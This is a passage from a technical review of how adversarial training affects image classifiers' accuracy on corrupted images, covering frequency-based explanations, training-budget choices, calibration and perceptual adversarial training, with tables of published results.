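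The low-pass filter for CIFAR-10 kept a 15 × 15 square of the 32 × 32 spectrum, about 22% of it. The high-pass filter was much milder and kept a 31 × 31 square. For ImageNet, with its 224 × 224 spectrum, the low-pass filter was 45 wide and the high-pass filter was 223 wide. The accuracies below are averages over five severities, with the ImageNet corruptions applied in memory.

| | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
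|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 42.9% | 48.9% | 38.4% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 90.6% | 74.9% | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

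Without any adversarial training, the low-pass filter improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it in fog and at low contrast, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every CIFAR-10 corruption, by less than 2 points in fog compared with 14 on shot noise. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy by 7 points in fog and 5 on contrast, but lowered it on the other ten corruptions tested. This is the best evidence that frequency reliance can cause such trade-offs, because only the filter differed.

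The low-pass filter results do not show that adversarial training works the same way. On CIFAR-10, the low-pass network lost 8 points in fog relative to the standard network, compared with 17 for the adversarially trained one, and it lost more than twice as much on contrast.

### The high-frequency share of a corruption

Yin and colleagues then looked for a relation across all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted version of image $X$, the change is $C(X)-X$. They applied a high-pass filter $H$ to the change and measured how much of its energy, the sum of squared values, survived:

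$$\text{high-frequency fraction} = \frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

This fraction is an average over all images and severities. The filter kept a 27 × 27 square containing 71% of the frequencies, so "high" here includes much of the middle of the spectrum. Noise with equal strength at every frequency would have a fraction of about 0.71.

For each of several networks, they plotted the fraction against the change in accuracy relative to the standard network and fitted a straight line. With adversarial training, Gaussian noise training and the low-pass filter, accuracy tended to rise at high fractions and fall at low ones. The high-pass filter showed the opposite tendency.

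Two features of this test limit what the line can explain. The change in accuracy includes the 9 points that adversarial training costs on clean images, so a low-frequency corruption can count in favour of the hypothesis even if the corruption itself does the network no extra harm. The fraction also does not depend on how strong the corruption is. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel value some proportion $s$ of the way towards the image's mean $m$, so, leaving aside rounding,

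$$C(X) - X = -s\,(X - m)$$

The proportion $s$ cancels out of the fraction, so the fraction is the same for mild and severe contrast reduction. But the loss on the contrast corruption grew steeply with severity.

### Training on noise that matches fog

If low-frequency damage is the trouble with fog, then training on low-frequency damage should help. Yin and colleagues tried this with what they called fog noise, a random sum of waves in which each wave has the same typical strength as in the fog corruption:

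$$\sum_{i,j} n_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad n_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

Here $\sigma_{i,j}$ matches the typical size of the fog corruption at position $(i,j)$. Fog noise and fog have the same statistics at each frequency, but training on fog noise made the network much worse in fog.

| Fog severity | Standard training | Training on fog noise | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% | −5.2 |
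| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% | −7.6 |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% | −12.8 |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% | −19.0 |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% | −28.0 |

At severity 5 the result is almost as bad as the adversarially trained network's 44.2%. The training did make the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves, as its heat map showed. Robustness to each of the waves that make up fog therefore does not guarantee robustness to fog.

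Yin and colleagues suggested that the pattern arises because most of the information in a photograph is at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy but can't easily learn to ignore low ones. They supported this with the filtering experiment on ImageNet, in which accuracy fell much faster when they removed low frequencies than when they removed high ones.

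The asymmetry makes it plausible that fog noise is a poor training signal, but it doesn't explain why robustness to low-frequency waves and accuracy in fog moved in opposite directions. One likely reason is that the strengths of the waves describe only part of a corruption. The waves in fog line up to form cloudy patches, whereas those in fog noise have independent random strengths. Blending in fog also weakens the underlying photograph, while adding noise does not. A heat map can't measure either effect because it adds one wave at a time to an intact image.

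### Adversarial perturbations are not purely high-frequency

Researchers had often assumed that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, and several proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it discards fine detail. Yin and colleagues tested this assumption by attacking each CIFAR-10 test image with PGD and averaging the spectra of the successful perturbations. Perturbations against the standard network were spread evenly across frequencies, which makes them high-frequency compared with a photograph. When the attack targeted the adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency, with a spectrum similar to that of natural images.

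The result explains why removing high frequencies is a weak defence. The standard network makes errors under noise at almost any frequency, so an attacker who can't use fine detail can use other frequencies instead. The result also suggests that during adversarial training, each update makes the network harder to fool with fine detail and the next attack uses coarser changes.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) explains why the perturbations differ between networks. PGD follows the loss gradient, so its perturbations are strongest at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. The paper measures this sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient and computing the share of power in each ring around the centre of the spectrum.

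Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet and low frequencies on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets.

### Shifted datasets whose spectra differ from photographs

Gavrikov and colleagues offered a related explanation for their results on the distorted ImageNet images they had used to compare networks with people. They computed the average spectrum of each test set and compared it with that of ordinary ImageNet images from the same categories. Low-contrast, rotated and power-equalised images (in which every picture has the same mix of frequency strengths) differed from ordinary images mainly at the lowest frequencies. High-pass filtered images, low-pass filtered images and images with uniform noise differed mainly at high frequencies.

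They noted that adversarial perturbations are small and barely alter an image's spectrum. Adversarial training therefore adds more examples with the spectrum of ordinary photographs, and they proposed that this harms accuracy on images with a different spectrum. On this account, the harm depends on the size of the difference, whether it is at low or high frequencies. This is consistent with the loss of accuracy on ImageNet images with uniform noise, a loss that Yin and colleagues' hypothesis does not predict.

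But standard training also uses only images with the ordinary spectrum, so the lack of other spectra can't by itself explain why adversarial training does worse. Gavrikov and colleagues explain the difference with the older idea that adversarial training makes networks rely less on high frequencies and more on the shapes that low frequencies carry.

The accuracies also fit the frequency explanation less neatly than the paper's text suggests. Gavrikov and colleagues describe a consistent decline on six test sets, including low-pass images, but accuracy on low-pass images rose slightly after ℓ2 training for two of the three convolutional networks. Phase-scrambled images, whose waves keep their strengths but lose their alignment, also differ from photographs at the lowest frequencies, yet both 50-layer networks did better on them after adversarial training.

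The norm of the training budget also mattered. Gavrikov and colleagues compared ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training on a wide 50-layer network, choosing pairs of budgets that gave about the same clean accuracy. These are the results for one pair.

| Test set | Standard training | ℓ2 budget of 3 | ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-pass images | 34.9% | 28.4% | 30.9% |
| Power-equalised images | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% |
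| Phase-scrambled images | 51.0% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Low-pass images | 40.6% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Low-contrast images | 82.4% | 35.6% | 33.1% |

They concluded that ℓ∞ training gives better accuracy on high-frequency data and ℓ2 training on low-frequency data. The differences are a few points, and neither norm avoided the large drop on contrast. Gavrikov and colleagues acknowledged that the frequency perspective does not explain everything they found. On images repainted in another picture's style, for example, adversarial training improved convolutional networks and made transformers worse. (A transformer divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them, while a convolutional network applies small local filters.)

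### What later frequency studies add

Several later studies confirm the shift towards low frequencies using different methods. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, removed three quarters of the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images before feeding them to an adversarially trained network. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.2%, and accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 43.1% to 46.1%. They also measured the ratio of the average level of the network's first-layer signals to the variation around it. Over training, this ratio rose from about 1 to 6.4 in the adversarially trained network and to 2.0 in the standard one.

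Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, also found less high-frequency content inside an adversarially trained network. In tests using random noise with different frequency limits, adversarial training made the network much less vulnerable to high-frequency noise but made little difference at very low frequencies. This effect is milder than the loss Yin and colleagues measured with low-frequency noise. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) likewise reports that adversarially trained networks depend heavily on low frequencies and make little use of high ones.

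Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, asked which part of an adversarial perturbation causes the model's errors. They applied low-pass filters to attacked images, letting through progressively more of the spectrum, and swapped frequency bands between clean images and their attacked copies.

For standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images rose as the low-pass filter widened, peaked at around 40% and then fell to zero once the higher frequencies came through. The middle and high frequencies therefore did the damage. For standard vision transformers, the low and middle frequencies already did damage, and accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones even with narrow filters. The same patterns appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and with four kinds of attack.

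Chen and colleagues confirmed in two adversarially trained convolutional networks that the damage shifts to the low and middle frequencies. They did not test adversarially trained transformers or common corruptions. Their findings may not carry over to transformers, because the damage in standard transformers is concentrated at different frequencies than in standard convolutional networks. They also suggest filtering as a defence, but their attacks did not take the filter into account. Yin and colleagues' results imply that an attacker who knew about the filter could use the remaining frequencies.

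*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares an adversarially trained transformer with a standard one on ImageNet. The perturbations that fooled the standard transformer were less high-frequency than those that fool a standard CIFAR-10 network, but they used middle frequencies more than the perturbations against the adversarially trained transformer did. The shift between the two transformers' perturbations was in the direction Yin and colleagues would expect, although on larger images it is partly a shift away from middle frequencies.

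*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) measured the band of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition. The band was two to four times as wide in standard networks as in people, and adversarial training widened it further. This is evidence against the idea that adversarially trained networks simply ignore high frequencies, which should make the band shrink from the top. The band's properties explained 66% of the variation in robustness among adversarially trained networks, but the study left open whether they cause it.

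The test itself may explain some of the widening. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes it as adding noise to grey, low-contrast images and marking the frequencies at which accuracy drops below 50%. Adversarially trained networks already do badly at low contrast, so even weak noise could push their accuracy below 50% at many frequencies.

### Low-frequency networks that do not fail in fog

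The most direct challenge to the hypothesis comes from Krishnamachari and colleagues. They trained networks with an extra penalty on sensitivity to unwanted frequencies, so that they could make a network sensitive to low frequencies without adversarial training. With $P_k$ for the share of gradient power at distance $k$ from the centre of the spectrum and $N$ for the image width, the low-frequency version minimises

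$$L + \lambda \sum_{k > N/6} P_k$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Another version rewards equal sensitivity to a wide range of frequencies. They tested these networks on 25 ImageNet categories, with corruptions at severity 2, against a network trained adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 3.

| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
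| Standard | 84.6% | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Low-frequency penalty (λ = 1) | 83.8% | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Wide-range penalty (λ = 0.5) | 88.5% | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

The low-frequency penalty improved accuracy on blur, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also slightly raised accuracy in fog and at low contrast, where the hypothesis predicts a fall. Adversarial training cut accuracy in fog by 31 points and did not help with blur. Sensitivity to low frequencies is therefore not enough to cause the loss in fog.

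The range counted as "low" here may be too wide to test the hypothesis. For images 224 pixels wide, the penalty applies only above 37 cycles per image, while fog may do its damage at much lower frequencies. But the adversarially trained network was not restricted to those lowest frequencies. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed everything above 20 cycles from the test images, its accuracy fell from 81.8% to 54.3%, almost the same as the standard network's 54.2%. The network trained with the low-frequency penalty still reached 67.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, the adversarially trained network reached 67.5% under heavy low-pass filtering, against 18.6% for the standard network. The evidence for low-frequency reliance is thus weaker on the larger images, where the fog loss was very large.

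Other ways of inducing a low-frequency bias also give mixed results. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) reports that L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, shifted a network towards low frequencies and made it more robust to reduced image resolution. But the same network lost accuracy faster than its baseline under Gaussian noise, even though a low-frequency bias is supposed to help most with noise.

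Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, found a similar disconnect between frequency reliance and robustness in networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex. Across these networks, robustness to attacks correlated strongly with reliance on a band of middle frequencies (a rank correlation of 0.98) and on low frequencies (0.87). But when they induced these preferences directly by training on partly scrambled images, the middle-frequency preference did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. The low-frequency preference improved it only modestly, even though it changed the networks' frequency reliance much more than matching the cortex had. They concluded that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of whatever makes the networks robust. Their networks were not adversarially trained,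 but the experiment shows that a strong correlation between frequency reliance and robustness does not establish that one causes the other.

The frequency of a disturbance may matter less in large models that combine images with text. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) found that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, is most sensitive to middle and high frequencies, much like the standard networks in Yin and colleagues' study. But *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that low-frequency, high-frequency and full-spectrum noise caused comparable instability in models that answer questions about images. PGD attacks succeeded 79% of the time when confined to low frequencies and 82% when confined to high ones.

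### Where the explanation works and where it fails

The frequency hypothesis is most useful for predicting gains on small images. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression all alter fine detail, and adversarial training improved CIFAR-10 accuracy on all of them. The hypothesis also correctly predicts that fog is a problem. On CIFAR-10, the evidence from heat maps, filtered noise and filtered networks is consistent. A developer can compute the spectrum of a new type of image degradation and make a reasonable first guess about whether an adversarially trained classifier will perform poorly on it.

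The frequency explanation can be wrong even for very low frequencies. Brightening an image adds a similar amount to every pixel, which is almost entirely a change at frequency zero. If the explanation held, brightening would be one of the worst corruptions for an adversarially trained network, but it barely affected the one trained on CIFAR-10. The predictions for blur and uniform noise also fail on larger images.

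Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, described the same pattern in terms of features rather than frequency. They proposed that noise mainly corrupts non-robust features, which predict the label but which a small perturbation can reverse, while fog and contrast mainly corrupt robust ones. They regarded this as compatible with the frequency account because researchers widely associate non-robust features with high frequencies. The feature account handles brightness better, since a coarse feature need not depend on the overall light level. It is harder to use for prediction, because nobody can compute from a new corruption alone which features it will damage.

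The losses at low contrast may have a simpler cause. Lowering contrast weakens all spatial frequencies except the average brightness by the same proportion, so it does not single out low frequencies. An adversarially trained network has learned not to react to small changes in pixel values, and at low contrast the differences that distinguish one object from another become small. Fog also reduces the photograph's contrast. This would explain why the losses grow so steeply with severity, and why a network with a low-frequency preference but no adversarial training avoids them. This conjecture could be tested by checking whether networks trained with smaller perturbation budgets lose less accuracy in fog and at low contrast.

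## How much does the training budget change the result?

Researchers usually train the robust networks they publish with budgets meant for resisting attackers, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞. Kireev and colleagues argue that these budgets explain why earlier studies found that adversarial training does little for common corruptions. Their evidence is strong for average accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is weaker for fog and contrast, where accuracy fell at every budget they reported, and for larger photographs, where the best budget raised accuracy by less than one point.

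### Average accuracy peaks at a small budget

Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Standard training reached 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 but lowered it slightly to 73.8% with the usual 8/255.

The network that Mądry and colleagues released also had a budget of 8/255, but it beat its standard counterpart by 3.7 points. Kireev and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to their smaller architecture and different training settings. Their own best network, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, gained 8.8 points, about 5 more than Mądry and colleagues' network. Changing only the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 1/255 added 8.9 points, so the budget could account for all of that 5-point gap. A tuned budget also helped on a larger network of the type Mądry and colleagues used, where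 corruption accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.8% with ℓ∞ training and 85.5% with ℓ2.

They picked these budgets by testing on the same corruptions they reported results for, which can make a method look better than it is. When they chose again using only the benchmark's four extra corruptions, they got the same budgets for CIFAR-10.

### Fog and contrast get worse at every budget

The ℓ2 results are more informative because Kireev and colleagues published them for each corruption. The table shows some of the corruptions and the average over all 15. The mCE in the last row is calculated from their published accuracies, with the standard network as the baseline.

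| ℓ2 training budget | 0 (standard) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 58.7% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 78.1% | 79.7% | 75.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Frost | 80.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 79.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
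| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 59.3% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| **Average of the 15** | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| **mCE** | 100 | 90 | 81 | 79 | 87 | 110 | 141 |

The best budget varies widely between corruptions. It is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise, while fog, contrast and brightness do best with no adversarial training. The average across corruptions peaks at 0.1. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by less than half of one intensity level.

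Average accuracy and mCE lead to the same conclusion at small budgets but opposite conclusions at larger ones. At a budget of 0.5, the commonly used test limit, average accuracy is still almost 5 points above standard training, but the mCE is 110 because errors in fog have more than tripled. The two measures also conflicted for Mądry and colleagues' network.

These results also support the conjecture that adversarial training hurts in fog and at low contrast because it teaches a network to ignore small differences between pixel values. If so, a larger budget should do more harm, and it does at every step in the table. But a steady decline would also fit the frequency explanation if reliance on low frequencies grows with the budget.

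### Why a large budget costs accuracy

Kireev and colleagues attribute the falling average to the loss of clean accuracy. A network that makes more mistakes on ordinary photographs will usually make more on degraded ones too. The extra robustness outweighs this loss only when the budget is small. Their tuned ℓ2 network's clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.6%.

Larger training budgets still lower accuracy on clean images in recent work. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a form of adversarial training that takes little compute, reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 87.9% at 4/255, 79.9% at 8/255, 72.2% at 12/255 and 67.7% at 16/255. On medical images, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) found that networks trained at 8/255 consistently scored slightly lower on ordinary test images than networks trained at 4/255.

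Robustness also carries over less well to new images when the budget is large. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that the gap between robustness on training images and on test images grew with the budget, in networks trained on four datasets with budgets up to 8/255.

Kireev and colleagues mixed ordinary images into each training batch, which might preserve clean accuracy at a larger budget. Batches with 25%, 50% and 75% adversarial images showed no advantage over adversarial images alone. They also tested AdvProp, which mixes the two kinds but normalises them separately inside the network. It averaged 82.9%, close to ordinary ℓ∞ training. Its accuracy on fog was 88.2%, almost the same as the standard network's, but its accuracy on contrast was 68.6%, 8 points below standard training.

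### Random noise and overfitting to one noise level

Adding Gaussian noise to training images is a simpler way to make a network tolerate small changes. It is also less reliable, and Kireev and colleagues trace the reason to the two training objectives. In an image with $d$ values, Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ almost always has an ℓ2 length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so training on it approximately minimises

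$$\mathbb{E}_{\|\delta\|_2 = \sigma\sqrt{d}}\left[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

This is an average over the surface of a sphere around each image, and a low average doesn't guarantee anything about the images inside the sphere. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss anywhere within its budget, including the interior.

In one experiment, networks were tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with added noise of varying strength. A network trained only with noise of standard deviation 0.05 had its lowest loss just below that level and higher loss for both weaker and stronger noise, an effect called σ-overfitting. The adversarially trained network did not show this effect.

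Leaving half of each batch without noise reduced the overfitting. Corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, higher than the 83.4% of the best ℓ2 adversarial training. This comparison somewhat favors the half-noise network, because Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions and training on it also helps with the other two noise types. On the 12 corruptions outside the noise family, the half-noise network averages 83.9% and the adversarially trained one 83.8%, compared with 80.1% for standard training and 79.4% for the network trained only on noisy images.

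On ImageNet-100 the overfitting was worse. All-noise training did best at the smallest noise level tried, 0.001, and even that lowered corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 46.7%. Half-noise training raised corruption accuracy to 55.2% but lowered clean accuracy by almost 3 points, and its loss still had a bump at a noise level of about 0.2.

Ford and colleagues drew a different noise level for each image, anywhere between zero and a maximum. Kireev and colleagues regard this as a compromise between the all-noise and half-noise schemes, so the poor fog results of Ford's networks may partly depend on the training recipe. However, the half-noise network still scored 78.7% in fog, about 10 points below standard training.

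### Larger photographs gain little

Tuning the training budget helped less on ImageNet-100. The tuned ℓ2 budget gained less than a point, and the best ℓ∞ budget that Kireev and colleagues found gained only 0.2 points, with 47.7% corruption accuracy against 47.5% for standard training. When they repeated one of their CIFAR-10 experiments with three random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. If the variation is similar on ImageNet-100, the ℓ∞ gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

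The tuned networks kept almost all of their clean accuracy (86.5% and 86.3%, against 86.6%), so lost clean accuracy cannot explain the small gains. The earlier conclusion that adversarial training does not help much on ImageNet-style photographs still holds after tuning, at least for this small network and the budgets tried.

### Calibration on corrupted images

A classifier usually gives a probability with its answer, which engineers can use to decide when to distrust it. The probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, the answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

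$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{15} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Lower values are better.

| Training | ECE, clean CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10-C | ECE, ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
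| Adversarial, tuned ℓ∞ budget | 3.9% | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial, tuned ℓ2 budget | 3.7% | 10.5% | 9.4% |

Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training cut expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10-C by more than a third but slightly worsened it on clean images. The improvement on CIFAR-10-C remained after temperature rescaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one number chosen on clean images. Rescaling lowered ECE to 11.3% for the standard network and 5.8% for the network adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations.

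On ImageNet-100-C, the benefit is doubtful. ℓ∞ training made calibration worse, and after rescaling, the ℓ2 network's calibration error of 6.5% was no better than the standard network's 6.4%.

A useless classifier can also have a low ECE. Kireev and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every category the same probability is perfectly calibrated. On CIFAR-10-C, ECE kept falling as the ℓ∞ budget grew, even though accuracy fell at large budgets. Their calibration figures pool all the corruptions, so a network could be well calibrated on average and still overconfident in fog, where adversarial training lowers its accuracy.

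### Adversarial training with a perceptual distance

ℓ2 distance is a poor measure of how damaged an image looks. On CIFAR-10-C, the average ℓ2 distance between an original and its elastic transformation falls from 7.4 at severity 1 to 4.8 at severity 5. At severity 5, a brightened image is further from the original than a foggy one, but fog reduces accuracy far more.

The learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) distance compares images by the signals they produce inside a trained network. With $\phi_l(x)$ for the signals in layer $l$ and $\alpha_l$ for the weight given to that layer,

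$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x, x')^2 = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Kireev and colleagues found that LPIPS distance tracked a standard network's error rate across corruption severities better than ℓ2 distance did, except for noise. Perceptual adversarial training limits the attacker by LPIPS distance instead of by pixel changes. This makes PGD harder to apply, because its projection back into the allowed set has no simple formula when the distance depends on a neural network.

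Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), avoids the projection by perturbing the network's internal signals directly. For each image, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the signals in several layers, including the input. It then moves each layer's signals one step along the gradient, with a separate ℓ2 limit for each layer, and updates the weights with all these perturbations in place. The method is called relaxed because the perturbed signals don't have to be ones that any image would produce.

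RLAT, which sets a more perceptual limit on the attacker, took 1.8 hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.3 for ordinary one-step adversarial training and 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier perceptual method. Its average corruption accuracy was 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 48.8% on ImageNet-100-C, 0.7 and 0.4 points higher than with ℓ2 training, and it also adds to the gains from data augmentation. But it did not recover the accuracy lost on fog and contrast, where it scored slightly lower than ℓ2 training, at 76.7% and 62.6%.

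### Robustness to other kinds of attack

The best budget also depends on which attacks the network must resist. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained 50-layer networks on ImageNet-100 against five kinds of attack, each over a range of budgets, and tested every network against every attack. One of the five, the elastic attack, warps the image by moving pixels up to a set amount. Training against it with large budgets improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks but lowered accuracy against all the other kinds. They stress that testing only one budget could not have revealed this effect.

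A longer study by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measures robustness with a score called UAR. For a given attack, it adds up a network's accuracy at six attack sizes and divides the total by the corresponding total for the best adversarially trained networks:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

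$\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)$ is the highest accuracy that any network trained against attack $A$ achieved at size $\varepsilon_k$. mUAR is the mean UAR over six attacks that defence designers are not supposed to train on, including elastic warping, fog and snow.

| ℓ∞ training budget | 0 (standard) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 86.7% | 86.2% | 85.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 74.5% | 70.8% |
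| UAR against ℓ∞ attacks | 7.3 | 46.4 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 89.1 | 88.1 |
| mUAR | 14.0 | 30.7 | 36.9 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 37.5 | 31.8 |

Up to 4/255, a larger budget improves robustness to both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Beyond 8/255, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks keeps rising up to 16/255, while robustness to the other six attacks falls. Someone who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would conclude that 16/255 was better than 4/255.

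Training in ℓ2 did better on the unfamiliar attacks, with a best mUAR of 50.7 at a budget of about 9.4 (on a 0 to 1 pixel scale). Kireev and colleagues found that the best ℓ2 budget for random corruptions on the same 100 categories was 0.1 or below, almost a hundred times smaller. The ratio is rough because the networks differ, but a budget chosen for worst-case changes of an unknown kind is clearly a bad guess for random ones.

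The best ℓ2 training substantially improved UAR against every attack except, again, fog. The benchmark's fog patterns are random, whereas Kang and colleagues take the same fog algorithm and use gradients to adjust the pattern, pushing the classifier towards a chosen wrong answer. They found that the random versions of their new attacks had little effect on classifiers, while the optimised versions caused confident errors. Because the fog attack tests the worst pattern an attacker could find, accuracy against it and accuracy on the benchmark's fog can't stand in for each other.

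### Adversarial accuracy at 8/255 after training at 1/255

A small budget improves average corruption accuracy but gives up some protection against adversarial attacks. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial robustness, unlike robustness to corruptions, does not extend far beyond the training budget. They do not report the accuracy of their 1/255 network under an 8/255 attack, and a brief search found no figure elsewhere.

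The closest evidence is the UAR against ℓ∞ attacks in the table above, which is 46.4 after training at 1/255 and 82.6 after training at 8/255. UAR pools attack sizes from 1/255 to 32/255, so neither number is an accuracy at 8/255. The attacks also tried to make the network predict one randomly chosen wrong category, which is harder than causing any error. A network trained at 1/255 would probably do worse against attacks that count any error as a success than its score of 46.4 suggests.

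In Kireev and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiments, a network trained at 1/255 reached 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images, while one trained at 8/255 scored 73.8%, below standard training. The gap could be larger for fog. In the ℓ2 results, accuracy in fog was 77.5% at the budget with the best average accuracy and 61.5% at 0.5. The 82.7% figure is therefore not evidence that a network trained at 8/255 to resist attackers also copes with bad weather. Similarly, published adversarial accuracies at 8/255 usually come from networks trained at about that budget, so they don't apply to a network trained at a small one.

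A large training budget does not guarantee adversarial accuracy. In the comparison in *SORA*, one competing method trained with a budget of 16/255 kept 74.9% clean accuracy but had 0% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, an instance of catastrophic overfitting. Developers therefore have to measure both accuracies on the network they deploy.

Recent papers that test several budgets rarely report accuracy on corrupted images. *SORA* gives only clean and adversarial accuracy for its four budgets, and the 2024 stability analysis concentrates on robustness to attacks. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* comes closest, testing 48 ImageNet networks of the same 50-layer design on ImageNet-C and other benchmarks. Some of these networks were adversarially trained with increasing ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. Accuracy under PGD attack did not correlate with accuracy on most of the other benchmarks.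 The analysis averages ImageNet-C with two other test sets, which hides any loss of accuracy on fog images. However, the networks and test code are public, so anyone could compare accuracy by corruption and budget without training a new network.

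## How do adversarially trained models do on datasets collected differently from the training set?

Adversarially trained networks usually score lower than standard networks on new, unaltered photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks and found a way to measure how much of such a deficit comes from lower clean accuracy. On re-collected photographs, lower clean accuracy explains almost all of the deficit of adversarially trained networks.

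### Effective robustness and the linear trend

Suppose network A classifies 80% of the original test images correctly and 75% of the new ones, while network B scores 90% and 76%. Network B is more accurate on both sets, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Accuracy on the new images alone doesn't show this difference, because a network that is better at classifying images tends to score higher on any test set.

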